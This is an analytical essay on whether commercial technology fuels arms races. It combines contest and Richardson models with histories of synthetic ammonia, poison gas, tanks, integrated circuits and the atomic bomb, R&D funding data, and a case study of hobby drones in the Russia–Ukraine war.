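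The effects of higher productivity do not cancel if only one country improves. Suppose a technology with no military use makes the first country four times as productive in consumer goods, while the second stays as it was. The first cuts its arms from 50 units to about 42, because its workers are now more valuable making consumer goods. The second raises its arms from 50 to about 83, because there is more to take and its own workers give up little by making weapons. Total arms rise by a quarter, and the less productive country wins two times in three.

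*Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar model to study technology transfers from a leading country to a lagging one. It compares dual-use technology, which helps to make both arms and consumer goods, with technology that helps to make only consumer goods. Suppose that the leader has the equivalent of 100 units of labour and the laggard 50, and that all goods can be seized. Each then produces 37.5 units of arms. If dual-use technology raises the laggard to 100, each produces 50. But if the laggard gets better only at making consumer goods, it arms less and the leader arms more.

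Either country may therefore refuse a transfer that would make both richer. The leader may withhold dual-use technology when the laggard is far behind and few goods are secure, because the laggard would use much of its new ability to produce arms. The laggard may turn down purely civilian technology because its larger output would tempt the leader to arm. Camacho and colleagues call this a low-technology trap, since it is most likely when the laggard starts far behind. They present the model as a way to think about American restrictions on technology exports to China and Russia.

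These models greatly exaggerate how much countries can take from each other, so they predict that two equal countries will put half their labour into arms, which no ordinary peacetime economy does. Camacho and colleagues make part of each country's output secure from seizure, and arms production falls as that part grows. For two equal countries to spend 2 per cent of their resources on arms instead of 50 per cent, 96 per cent of their output would have to be secure. If all of it were secure, neither country would make any arms, however productive its industry became. So rising productivity can enlarge arsenals only when countries threaten each other's wealth.

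### Richardson's reaction equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, took a different approach. His model has no prize, and his governments do not calculate what they will gain. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets it out, countries A and B have arms x and y, which change over time according to two equations:

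rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

rate of change of y = lx − by + h

The terms ky and lx represent each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms ax and by represent what Richardson called fatigue, the burden of a country's own arms, which slows its further arming. The constants g and h stand for grievances that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

If the two countries are identical, their arms settle at g/(a − k), provided fatigue (a) is stronger than the reaction (k). For example, if g is 10, a is 1 and k is 0.5, each country ends up with 20 units of arms. Suppose civilian technology makes weapons cheaper, which makes a given arsenal less of a burden and lowers a to 0.6. Each country now ends up with 100 units. If a falls below 0.5, their arms grow without limit.

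Cheaper weapons are therefore much more dangerous in Richardson's model than in the contest model. Contestants who can buy arms at a tenth of the price buy ten times as many and then stop, because more would not be worth the money. Richardson's countries stop only if the burden grows faster than their reaction to each other. Richardson wrote that his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Governments eventually consider their budgets, so growth without limit is unrealistic, but a panicked government may behave as his equations describe for a few years.

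The evidence for Richardson's equations is weak. He found support in the growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, but he noted that other wars had no arms race before them. Smith reports that most reviews of later research find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fit better than most. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 showed some signs of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have stopped at about the time both became nuclear powers. The meaning of some terms is also unclear. The number a could measure fatigue, the speed at which a country moves towards a planned arsenal, or bureaucratic inertia, and cheaper weapons would reduce it only if it measures fatigue.

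Similar growth in two countries' arms does not prove that they are reacting to each other. Smith points out that each budget may be growing for domestic reasons, or both countries may be responding to a third. Two countries that were only modernising could also show similar growth.

### Can better technology start a rivalry?

Tullock's formula is ill-suited to explaining how a rivalry begins. If neither side has any arms, the first to spend even a penny wins the whole prize, so two rivals can never remain unarmed. Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw, since countries often live in peace and sometimes one surrenders without a fight. He proposed a formula in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, not their ratio as in Tullock's. When the difference is small, the outcome is close to even. Hirshleifer thought this formula more suitable when information is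 poor, when the weaker side has places to hide, or when the victor is too exhausted to take everything.

In Hirshleifer's formula, rival 1's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(k(m2 − m1))), where k measures how much a given difference in spending matters and is unrelated to Richardson's k. When both sides are unarmed, the first unit of spending raises a rival's expected winnings by kV/4, where V is the value of the prize. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and V is 100, so the first unit brings in exactly what it costs. Every later unit brings in less, so neither side gains by arming, and peace is an equilibrium.

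If civilian technology makes everyone's arms ten times as effective, k rises to 0.4 and the first unit of spending is now worth 10. A country that spends about 9 while the other stays unarmed wins 97 per cent of the time and ends up with about 88 after subtracting what it spent, compared with 50 if both stay at peace. The other country can work this out too, so peace is no longer an equilibrium. Two countries that were content to be unarmed now have a reason to arm against each other, even though neither government's aims have changed and the technology improved both sides' arms equally.

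This result is the best support for the competition claim from the simple models. But it assumes, as all the contest models here do, that rivals know the value of the prize and each other's abilities, choose their spending at the same time, and each act as a single person who cares only about average gains. The models also leave out accidents, which are central to models of races in which rivals give up safety for speed.

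Above all, the two countries already want the same thing and would take it by force if doing so took few enough resources. In Hirshleifer's formula, arming becomes worthwhile when the prize is worth more than 4/k. The tenfold improvement lowers that threshold from 100 to 10. A dispute worth 50, which used to be too small to arm over, now gives countries a reason to arm, but a dispute worth 5 still does not.

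## Were governments absent when civilian technologies became weapons?

The contest models start after weapons have improved, so they leave out the people who turned a civilian product into a weapon. For each technology, it helps to ask who paid for the invention, who paid for the conversion, whether the rivals were already competing, and how long the conversion took. The case for an invisible-hand arms race would be strongest if private firms paid for the invention, conversion was quick and cheap, and the rivalry began only afterwards.

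The table applies these questions to four commercial technologies and, for contrast, to the atomic bomb. The times are approximate and run from the first serious proposal or decision to make the weapon until its first production or use.

| Technology and weapon | Who paid for the invention | Who paid for the conversion | Were the rivals already competing? | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
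| Synthetic ammonia, for explosives | BASF, a chemical company | BASF and the German government | Yes, at war | 8 months |
| Dye-industry chemicals, for poison gas | Chemical companies | Governments | Yes, at war | 4 months |
| Tracked tractors, for tanks | Makers of farm machinery | British government | Yes, at war | 19 months |
| Integrated circuits, for missile guidance | Texas Instruments and Fairchild | US government | Yes, in the Cold War | 3 years |
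| Nuclear fission, for bombs | Universities and research institutes | US government | Yes, at war | 3 years |

### Fertiliser, dyes and tractors

Ammonia is the starting point for nitrogen fertiliser, but chemists can also turn it into nitric acid to make explosives such as TNT. In 1909 Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, built an apparatus that made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air. A BASF team under Carl Bosch worked on an industrial version from 1908 and opened the first plant at Oppau in 1913, according to the company's history *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant*. BASF wanted to sell fertiliser, and Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial* describes the project as a gamble with the company's finances.

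Germany imported nitrates from Chile for its explosives, and the war cut off the supply. BASF's *1914* recounts that by late 1914 the army was short of ammunition and the government gave ammonia production the highest priority. Carl Bosch of BASF promised the army that the company would replace the Chilean nitrates. The government raised its subsidy offer from four to six million marks, and Bosch came under pressure to enlarge the plant before anyone had signed a contract.

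The ammonia plant that BASF had built to feed people helped Germany to keep fighting. The German patent office, DPMA, says the army would soon have been defenceless without BASF's ammonia. This is probably too strong, since Germany also obtained nitrogen compounds in other ways. The patent office puts the plant's output at more than 500,000 tons a year, but Mental Floss gives that figure as the capacity and puts production at about half.

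Poison gas took even less time. German firms had almost a world monopoly on organic chemicals before 1914, according to HistoryNet, and the dye industry already handled chlorine and phosgene in bulk. On 22 April 1915, a few months after Haber proposed the idea, German troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders near Ypres. The army had to train soldiers and wait for the right wind, but the chlorine needed almost no further work.

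Other countries found it harder. The United States had little capacity to make war gases, which had few peacetime uses and were harder and more dangerous to mass-produce than explosives, according to an exhibition at Villanova University on the "chemists' war". Distillations magazine recounts that Charles Flandin, who went to Paris in early 1917 to study how the armies organised gas warfare, concluded that the work should be "less military than industrial". Germany first used mustard gas in July 1917, and Britain could not use its own until September 1918.

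Governments did not always see what their chemists could offer. In *The Role of Scientific Research in Weapon Development*, the arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg retells a story in which the American Chemical Society offered its members' help to the secretary of war when the United States entered the war. The secretary asked the society's representative to come back the next day, then declined because he had found that the War Department already had a chemist.

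The tank had its origins in tracked tractors, which farmers in California bought from Benjamin Holt's company because wheels sank into soft ground. The British army used Holt tractors to pull heavy guns. In February 1915 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, set up a committee to develop an armoured vehicle that could cross trenches. William Foster & Co., a farm machinery maker in Lincoln, built the prototype with an engine from one of its own tractors. Commercial tracks from America failed in the trials, so the company's engineers had to design new ones. Tanks first went into battle in September 1916.

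Germany had one of the world's leading motor industries, with firms such as Daimler and Benz, and its latent military capability was at least comparable to Britain's. Yet it built only about 20 tanks of its own design during the First World War, because the German army gave tanks a low priority.

These three cases support the capability claim, because private firms had done much of the work before any army took an interest. They support the competition claim much less, because the countries were already at war when the conversions began. The products therefore could not have caused the rivalry, and the cases cannot show what would have happened in peacetime. Gas warfare did become a contest in which each side responded to the other with new gases and better masks, but Huntington's definition of an arms race covers only peacetime competition. The choice of cases also favours the capability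 claim, since a history of famous weapons leaves out the civilian inventions that no army wanted.

### Integrated circuits and the atomic bomb

An integrated circuit combines transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor designed a version that was easier to manufacture. Their companies paid for the work, although Texas Instruments already sold electronics to the armed forces. In 1962 the builders of the Minuteman II, an American nuclear missile, chose integrated circuits for its guidance computer, which had to be small and light. The missile entered service in the mid-1960s, almost twenty years into the Cold War.

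Later guided weapons drew on a much larger electronics industry. The physicist Kosta Tsipis described the modern cruise missile as a combination of miniature electronics and a small, efficient jet engine. In his "building-block" account, a major weapon often appears when several seemingly unrelated technologies mature and engineers combine them. Political and military leaders choose from what the engineers offer and decide how much to spend on it, but they rarely order such a weapon at the outset.

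Leitenberg quotes this account in *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control* and accepts that weapons depend on progress in many separate fields, but he denies that they emerge without orders from above. American, Soviet, British and Chinese leaders all ordered their countries' nuclear weapons, and expert committees set the direction of other major systems. He objects to Shapley's "technology creep" for the same reason, since governments built their military laboratories to produce this kind of steady improvement. He finds "extremely little" sign of a technological imperative in decisions to develop and buy weapons.

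Leitenberg's evidence is convincing for military research. It is less relevant to electronics that firms develop for civilian customers, because governments don't have to order those improvements.

The development of the atomic bomb was state-led from the beginning. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission at a research institute in Berlin in December 1938, when no company was selling reactors or planning to. The American government organised the Manhattan Project in 1942 and had bombs by 1945. Commercial nuclear power came in the 1950s and borrowed heavily from military work. BASF would have been making ammonia in 1913 even if Germany had had no army, but there would have been no atomic bomb in 1945 without a government programme.

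### A state origin one step back

The best objection to the idea of an invisible-hand arms race is that the "commercial" technology often came from the state. For example, Texas Instruments and Fairchild paid for the invention of integrated circuits, but the circuits cost many times more than separate transistors, and military and space programmes wanted them when ordinary customers did not. Draper's Instrumentation Laboratory, which had worked on missile guidance, ordered large numbers for the computer that steered the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon.

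According to figures compiled by the economist John Tilton, the American government's military and space programmes bought all the integrated circuits that American firms produced in 1962, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share to 37 per cent. Commercial buyers became the main customers after public money had paid for the expensive early years, when manufacturers learned to make the circuits reliably.

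In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments often take the early risks that private investors avoid, and that companies later build profitable products on the results. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on publicly funded technologies such as the internet and satellite navigation. Both began as American defence projects. A government that worries about a rival's commercial electronics may therefore be worrying about the delayed effects of that rival's military spending, which would be a case of Nozick's hidden hand.

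However, not every important technology has such a history. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) mention research on the US Army Signal Corps's role in developing the transistor, but they point out that steam engines and electricity began commercially. Military investment can therefore help start major technologies, but they don't always need it. Public funding also doesn't imply an intention to race. An official might use a defence budget to pay for a computer network just so that researchers can share machines.

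Economists have tried to measure how much private research depends on defence money. This is difficult because governments may favour industries that are growing anyway, which makes public funding look more effective than it is. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) addresses this problem by using predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on how promising an industry looks. It covers industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual French firms. On average, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research.

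The percentages apply to different totals. In an industry where the government spends 100 million dollars on research and firms spend 200 million, another 10 million of public money would bring in 10 to 12 million of private money. Private research also increased in the same industry in other countries. So one state's defence programme can speed up commercial progress at home and abroad, and some of that progress may later make that state's weapons obsolete.

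The estimate supports Mazzucato's view that public money leads to private work that would not otherwise have happened. But it also suggests that most private research does not depend on this money. If the same relationship held for very large changes, which the study does not establish, halving government research would reduce private research by about 30 per cent. Civilian technology would still advance, but more slowly.

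### Who pays for research now

The objection was stronger during the Cold War than it is today. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 per cent of American research and development (R&D), and American defence research alone made up 36 per cent of the world's R&D, according to *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a report for the US Congress (Sargent and Gallo 2021). By 2019 the federal share had fallen to 21 per cent, and American defence research made up only 3.1 per cent of the world total. These shares fell even though federal R&D spending more than doubled after inflation, because business spending grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level and other countries expanded their research too.

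The newest official figures show American R&D funding continuing to shift from the federal government to business. Business paid for 75 per cent of R&D in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Executive Summary*, and the federal government paid for 19 per cent, according to the Association of American Universities. The Center's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) shows federal funding falling from 1.86 per cent of national output in 1964 to 0.63 per cent in 2024. Business funding was below 1 per cent throughout the 1960s and reached 2.54 per cent in 2024.

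Companies also do less of the government's research. According to the Center's yearly tables, they carried out 57 per cent of federally funded R&D in 1964 and 19 per cent in 2024. An American firm's laboratory is therefore much less likely to be working on a government contract than it was when engineers designed the Minuteman II.

These figures show who pays for this year's research, not where its ideas came from. The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, with 40 per cent of the total against 34 per cent for business, so a product that looks purely commercial in 2040 may depend on public research from the 2020s. Military work also makes up a growing share of R&D in the government's own laboratories. The Center reported in September 2026 that R&D in Defense Department facilities rose by 16 per cent in the 2025 financial year, while R&D in civilian federal facilities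 fell by 14 per cent. Commercial and state research are harder to separate in China, which probably overtook the United States as the largest performer of R&D in 2024.

As businesses took over more of the research, armed forces began to look for technology in commercial markets. *New technology and the U.S. military industrial complex* (Dunne and Sköns, 2021) describes military technology as ahead of civilian technology until the 1990s. Arms makers then increasingly used civilian parts, including semiconductors for fighter aircraft and cruise missiles. In 2014 the Pentagon started an initiative to keep its technological lead, but it soon became clear that its usual arms suppliers could not do this alone. Under Ashton Carter, who became defence secretary in 2015, the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley and simplified the rules for buying from commercial firms.

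Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, visited an air force drone centre in Nevada in 2016. He found people reviewing almost all the information themselves, although software that could recognise images was already widely available. Google later won a $17 million subcontract to supply such software for identifying drone targets. Arms companies were used to buying the smaller firms whose technology they needed, but Dunne and Sköns point out that the large technology companies are too big to buy.

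This change weakens the objection that a government is always behind the original invention. The state was still involved, because the Pentagon sought out the software, paid for it and decided how to use it. Governments now have less control over what becomes technically possible, but they still do most of the work of turning civilian technologies into weapons.

### Why governments adopt some technologies and ignore others

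Armed forces have often turned down useful inventions. The British Admiralty once rejected iron ships on the grounds that iron sinks and wood floats, according to Leitenberg's study. In 1837 the surveyor of the Royal Navy argued that nobody could steer a ship with a propeller at the stern. Some of this was ignorance, but the Admiralty also feared that steam would be fatal to a navy whose strength lay in sailing ships, and a French king paid an inventor not to develop a kind of submarine. A state that leads in the old weapons has a reason to delay the new ones, at least until a rival adopts them.

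*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers a way to judge which technologies deserve a government's attention. It defines a product's strategic level as its importance multiplied by its externality and its nationalization. Importance is the product's economic or military usefulness. Externality refers to benefits or risks that firms and individual armed services do not fully take into account, such as the knowledge that other companies gain from one company's research. Nationalization is the degree to which these effects help or harm one country relative to its rivals.

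Because the factors multiply, a product that scores close to zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are important, but a government can easily buy them on the world market or from its existing factories, so it need not give them special attention. Basic medical research has large external benefits, but rival countries also receive them. Even nuclear weapons may score low on externality, because governments already manage their effects directly.

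A product's strategic level can also change quickly. Before the war, Germany could buy nitrates from Chile like any other customer. The blockade turned this routine import into what Ding and Dafoe call a dependency, an essential product with few substitutes whose supply an enemy can cut off. Within months, the ammonia process that had been one company's investment in fertiliser became a concern of the War Ministry, because Germany had lost access to Chilean nitrates.

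The formula is meant as advice for leaders, so it does not predict which technologies will become weapons. Cheap products that anyone can buy may score low and still spread through armies, because a unit can acquire them without a national programme. Hobby drones are a recent example. Such products may be the most likely to produce an arms race that no government planned.

Some technologies spread so widely that no single decision could cover them. Ding and Dafoe examine electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds uses throughout the economy and needs changes in many other technologies to have its full effect. The first electric generators for industry appeared in the 1870s, but factories did not get the full benefit until the 1920s. Replacing one steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came after owners rearranged their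 factories so that each machine had its own motor.

The military effects were just as gradual. French forces used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871. Electric firing later let one officer fire all of a ship's guns together, and about half of the British battle fleet had a central firing system by 1914. During the First World War, British radio intelligence broke German ciphers and helped to defeat the U-boats. Electricity also raised the output of weapons factories. None of these changes on its own looks like the start of an arms race, and in the 1870s nobody could have predicted them all.

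Political scientists disagree about whether such technologies help weaker states catch up. Daniel Drezner argues that they spread quickly from leaders to laggards because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low. Michael Horowitz considers the same possibility for AI. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning one generator is very different from running an electrified army, which needs engineers, suppliers and power stations. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but could not keep up with Britain afterwards. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

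Russia lagged behind Britain in many things, so its slow progress may not have been due to the special character of electricity. Ding and Dafoe try to allow for this by comparing how the two countries adopted submarines, a much narrower technology from the same period. This check is reasonable, but two countries and two technologies are too few to establish the cause.

In the basic contest model, rivals spend most when they are evenly matched. If Drezner is right, commercial progress in a general-purpose technology should make existing rivalries more expensive. If Ding and Dafoe are right, it may instead give the country with the stronger industry such a large advantage that its rival has less reason to compete.

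## How did hobby drones become a main weapon of the war in Ukraine?

Small drones are a good test of Drezner's view that technologies developed by private firms spread quickly to weaker states. Before 2022, most owners of small drones were photographers, surveyors, farmers and hobbyists. Ukraine, which had far less artillery than Russia, made at least 4 million military drones in 2025. By several estimates, drones have caused more than half of Russia's losses.

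### From the racing hobby to the front line

A camera drone such as the Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI, hovers steadily and sends back video. Soldiers use it mainly to find targets and drop small explosives. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is faster and usually cheaper, and its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Hobbyists raced these drones through obstacle courses, and soldiers fly them into vehicles and trenches.

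Demand from other markets had already made drone parts cheap. Phone makers bought small cameras, motion sensors and lithium batteries in enormous numbers, while hobbyists and film crews supported a smaller industry in motors, radios and flight controllers. Much of the manufacturing was in China. The Kyiv Independent's *'Little by little away from China'* describes DJI as state-sponsored and reports that, by some counts, it has 75 per cent of the world drone market. The Chinese state may therefore have helped the industry grow, but the industry's customers mostly wanted to film weddings or inspect roofs.

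After Russia invaded Crimea and eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers started to modify small commercial drones for combat, and the Russians then did the same, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. By 2015, some drones in Ukraine were dropping explosives. By 2016, Islamic State was also using small commercial drones in Mosul.

Free software made it easier to convert hobby drones into weapons. Many Ukrainian makers of attack drones now use Betaflight, an open-source program that controls multi-rotor drones in flight. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, argue that such openness lowers the barrier for both states and armed groups. How much it lowers the barrier depends on how mature the work is and in what form people share it. Someone starting from a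 theoretical paper on flight control has years of engineering left to do, much more than someone starting from a tested program with good instructions. But Righetti and Boulanin consider the falling price of commercial drones the main factor in Ukraine.

After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukrainian soldiers wanted many more drones than their army could supply. Officials could not order first-person-view (FPV) drones through the usual channels because the military's equipment lists had no name for them, according to *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Volunteers raised money from the public in Ukraine and abroad. Many private groups assembled drones in home workshops, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study from the Polish research institute OSW. This produced a confusing variety of drones, and Ukraine's drone forces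 now operate more than 250 models.

The FPV drone became a main weapon because Ukraine was short of artillery shells. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) describes the drone's arrival on the battlefield in 2023 as a response to that shortage.

### Governments become the main customers

In 2023 the Ukrainian government created a separate budget of 30 billion hryvnias, roughly $800 million, to buy unmanned systems from commercial firms. CSIS put this kind of spending at about 165 billion hryvnias by 2025, nearly a third of what the state spent on weapons and military equipment. Including money from local authorities and volunteers, the share approached half.

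Firms still pay for most of the early development. They bring working prototypes to the army, which tests them and buys the useful ones at the market price. Private investors therefore take the early risk, which reverses the pattern Mazzucato describes, but they take it because they expect the army to buy. A company that designs a drone for this market is a private arms maker, even if its founders used to build racing drones.

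Ukraine's drone production grew several hundredfold in two years, from 3,000–5,000 in 2022 to more than 2.2 million in 2024, according to estimates published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) puts output at 4 million or more in 2025 and reports a deputy defence minister's plan for 7 million in 2026. Denys Shmyhal, then the defence minister, said that about 3 million of the drones the army received in 2025 were first-person-view (FPV) drones.

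Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 differ widely. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* expected 5 to 6 million drones. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expected 8 to 9 million FPVs alone, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The Security and Defense Council's figure of more than 8 million FPVs is the industry's capacity, and a shortage of money or parts may keep actual output lower.

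Most figures for Russian drone production come from Ukraine, and they conflict. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence thought Russia was aiming to make 2 million FPV drones that year, according to the Kyiv Independent. In April 2026 Ukraine's General Staff said Russia planned to make more than 7 million in 2026, an increase of 3 million, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). That would put Russian output in 2025 at about 4 million, twice the earlier target. TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence estimates of only 1.2 to 1.8 million Russian drones a year. Russia's own statistics office recorded 117 per cent more drone production in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Ukrainian News, which supports the claim of fast growth but doesn't settle the total.

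### What the drones replaced

An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security, while a Western 155-millimetre artillery shell typically costs several thousand dollars. But OSW reports that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes do not destroy their target, largely because of armour and jamming. At that rate, an army uses 2.5 to 5 drones for each target it destroys, which costs roughly $750 to $2,000, not counting the pilots or the other drones that find the targets.

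Drones save even more money at long range. Russia's Shahed attack drone costs as little as $50,000, while the country's best cruise missile costs millions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Fire Point builds 100 attack drones every day, all day* (2025). However, the Shahed is an Iranian military design, so commercial industry contributed more to its parts than to its design.

Estimates of the damage drones do vary with the source and with what is counted. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, attributed more than 90 per cent of Russian losses to drones (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*). Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, attributed about 60 per cent of the damage from all fire along the front to drones and the other 40 per cent to artillery (*Oleksandr Syrskyi*, Odessa Journal). Jack Watling of RUSI attributed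 two-thirds of the destruction of Russian tanks, vehicles and other equipment in one year to drones. The lowest range is in *Syrsky*, a Kyiv Post article, which reports that most Ukrainian army estimates put losses caused directly by drones at between a quarter and a half.

Part of this gap probably reflects drones and artillery working together, since a drone may find a target for a gun or disable a vehicle that artillery then destroys. Fedorov also had a reason to prefer a high figure, since he had promoted the drone programme for years. On the Ukrainian side, ISW, an American think tank, relays data from one medical facility near Pokrovsk, where FPV attacks along roads caused 70 per cent of the injuries to soldiers and civilians.

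Drones can account for a large share of losses without having increased the total. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that Russian firepower accounted for more than 70 per cent of Ukrainian losses in 2022, before FPVs arrived in large numbers. Drones then took over much of the killing that shells had done. Russia also uses them alongside artillery and guided bombs, but it still struggles to turn this combined firepower into decisive breakthroughs.

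Drones have made it harder to attack on the ground. Vehicles can barely move within 15 kilometres of the eastern front, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*. Firsov says Russian assault groups that once numbered in the dozens now often consist of a few people. In this respect, FPV drones have acted more like barbed wire, which slowed attackers, than like tanks. Hobby technology did give a poorer army precise weapons in huge numbers, but some of that power was used for defence.

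### Jammers and cables

According to an estimate cited by OSW, jamming may have disabled up to 75 per cent of the drones used by both sides in 2024. Ukrainian designers concentrated on software that recognises a target and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres without a radio link. Russian units adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to jam.

Ukraine tried fibre-optic drones in 2023 and abandoned them. Russia began to use them in the summer of 2024 and had them in large numbers by early 2025, when they helped to drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian troops received their first new models that April. Jamming had made fibre-optic guidance worth its extra weight and cost, and neither army needed a scientific breakthrough to adopt it. The method is decades old, and an early Soviet anti-tank missile also trailed a wire.

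Both governments have also reorganised their forces. Ukraine established a separate branch for unmanned systems in June 2024, and Vladimir Putin ordered one in the autumn of 2025. In *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects the Russian reform to produce about 190 battalions. Russia also plans to train a million drone specialists and offer drone courses in 75 per cent of its schools by 2030.

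This competition meets Huntington's definition of an arms race, except that it is happening in wartime. Each side watches what the other deploys and deliberately responds. The Ukrainian General Staff announced Russia's plan for 7 million drones and Ukraine's response in the same statement.

### Chinese parts on both sides

DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and said that it made its products for civilian use, but its drones kept reaching both armies through resellers. According to OSW, Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 drones of up to 7 kilograms from China in 2024, which was 98 per cent of its imports in that class.

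Other robot makers have tried to limit how their products are used. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its general-purpose robots, and it joined five other organisations, including the Chinese company Unitree, in an open letter calling for regulation. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that developers could enforce such rules by denying violators software updates or access, but this would probably do little to deter an army that loses a drone within days of buying it.

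Ukrainian FPV makers originally bought almost all their parts from Chinese firms. The Ukrainian Defence Industry Council and the Snake Island Institute estimated that the Chinese share of components in Ukrainian drones fell to about 38 per cent in 2025 (The Public, *Ukraine has reached a new stage in drone production*). Customs data show that China directly supplied nearly 90 per cent of imported drone parts at the beginning of 2024 and 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026 (AP, *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*). But many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were probably Chinese too. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told AP that replacing all Chinese parts with Western ones could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount.

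Russia buys from the same markets. Ukrainian military intelligence found that 60 to 65 per cent of the parts in the Russian drones it examined were Chinese (Kohanets, *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report*). Newer Russian models rely more on American electronics. In a jet-powered drone shot down in August 2026, investigators identified at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them American (Shumlianskyi, 2026, *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*). The American parts included processors from Texas Instruments, whose chips reach Russian weapons despite American sanctions.

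The Chinese government can influence this trade more than any manufacturer can. It has been tightening export controls on drones and related equipment since 2023, and says it opposes the military use of civilian drones. The restrictions have not affected both armies equally. In August 2025 Russia received 328,000 miles of Chinese fibre-optic cable and Ukraine received 72 miles, according to a Washington Post report cited in Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine’s last drone supply route after flooding Russia* (2025). That October a Ukrainian industry representative said China had also begun to block sales to Poland and the Baltic states because those countries passed parts on to Ukraine.

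Since 18 November 2026, Chinese exporters have needed licences for several more drone components, including jet and electric engines, radio transmitters and speed controllers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner welcomed the rules but noted that they omit navigation modules, some cameras and the anti-jamming antennas found in Russian drones. A government makes a strategic choice when it decides which orders to license, even if the firms that may sell to both armies don't care who wins.

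### Did cheap drones cause the competition?

Hobby drones were commercial products that people armed because of Russia's invasions of Ukraine. As with the tractor and the tank, private companies paid for the original invention, and the rivals were already competing when it was adapted for war. Unlike with the tank, volunteers paid for much of the early conversion, before either government had a large programme. Conversion was also quicker. Researchers at RUSI documented FPV designs that went from a request at the front to mass production in about two months.

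The case therefore gives little support to the competition claim, because Russia and Ukraine would have been trying to defeat each other in 2023 even without racing drones. Cheap parts may still have made the contest larger. In the basic contest model, both sides spend more when the weaker one catches up, and drones helped Ukraine make up for its lack of shells. However, nobody can observe the same war without drones, and Ukraine might otherwise have spent the money on artillery.

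Countries at peace would provide better evidence. The Pentagon has ordered 1,320 more attack drones from a Ukrainian company, and in July 2026 Ukraine licensed its first export of finished combat drones, to the United States Army. Estonia's intelligence service wants NATO to prepare for a Russian army that uses drones on a large scale. But these governments are modernising in response to a war and an adversary they already feared, so cheap drones did not create their rivalry either.

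Armed groups that could never afford an air force can also use this technology. *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel* (2026) reports that surgeons in the region now treat people wounded in terrorist drone attacks. The drones cause more wounds to the head, neck and arms than roadside bombs do.

### Could drones cause a catastrophe?

The war has not reached catastrophic scale, in the sense of killing or wounding a large share of humanity. CSIS estimated that Russia had suffered close to 1.2 million casualties since February 2022, according to UNITED24 Media. That figure includes the wounded and covers every kind of weapon, and it equals about one person in 7,000 worldwide. Even with Ukraine's losses added, the total would still be far too small to meet that description.

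A person using FPV drones can also kill far fewer people than one using a nuclear or biological weapon. Each drone carries a small explosive and usually needs a pilot, so the number of deaths depends heavily on how many drones and trained people an army has. But Righetti and Boulanin note that only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can produce nuclear or biological weapons, whereas any motivated person could build an armed robot from commercial parts.

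Automation could remove the need for a pilot. Ukraine has tested drones that find and attack vehicles on their own. A human still decides whether to strike, but OSW expects that to change. One person might then launch hundreds of drones. Killing millions of people this way would still take an enormous supply of drones and explosives, which a state is more likely to have than a small group.

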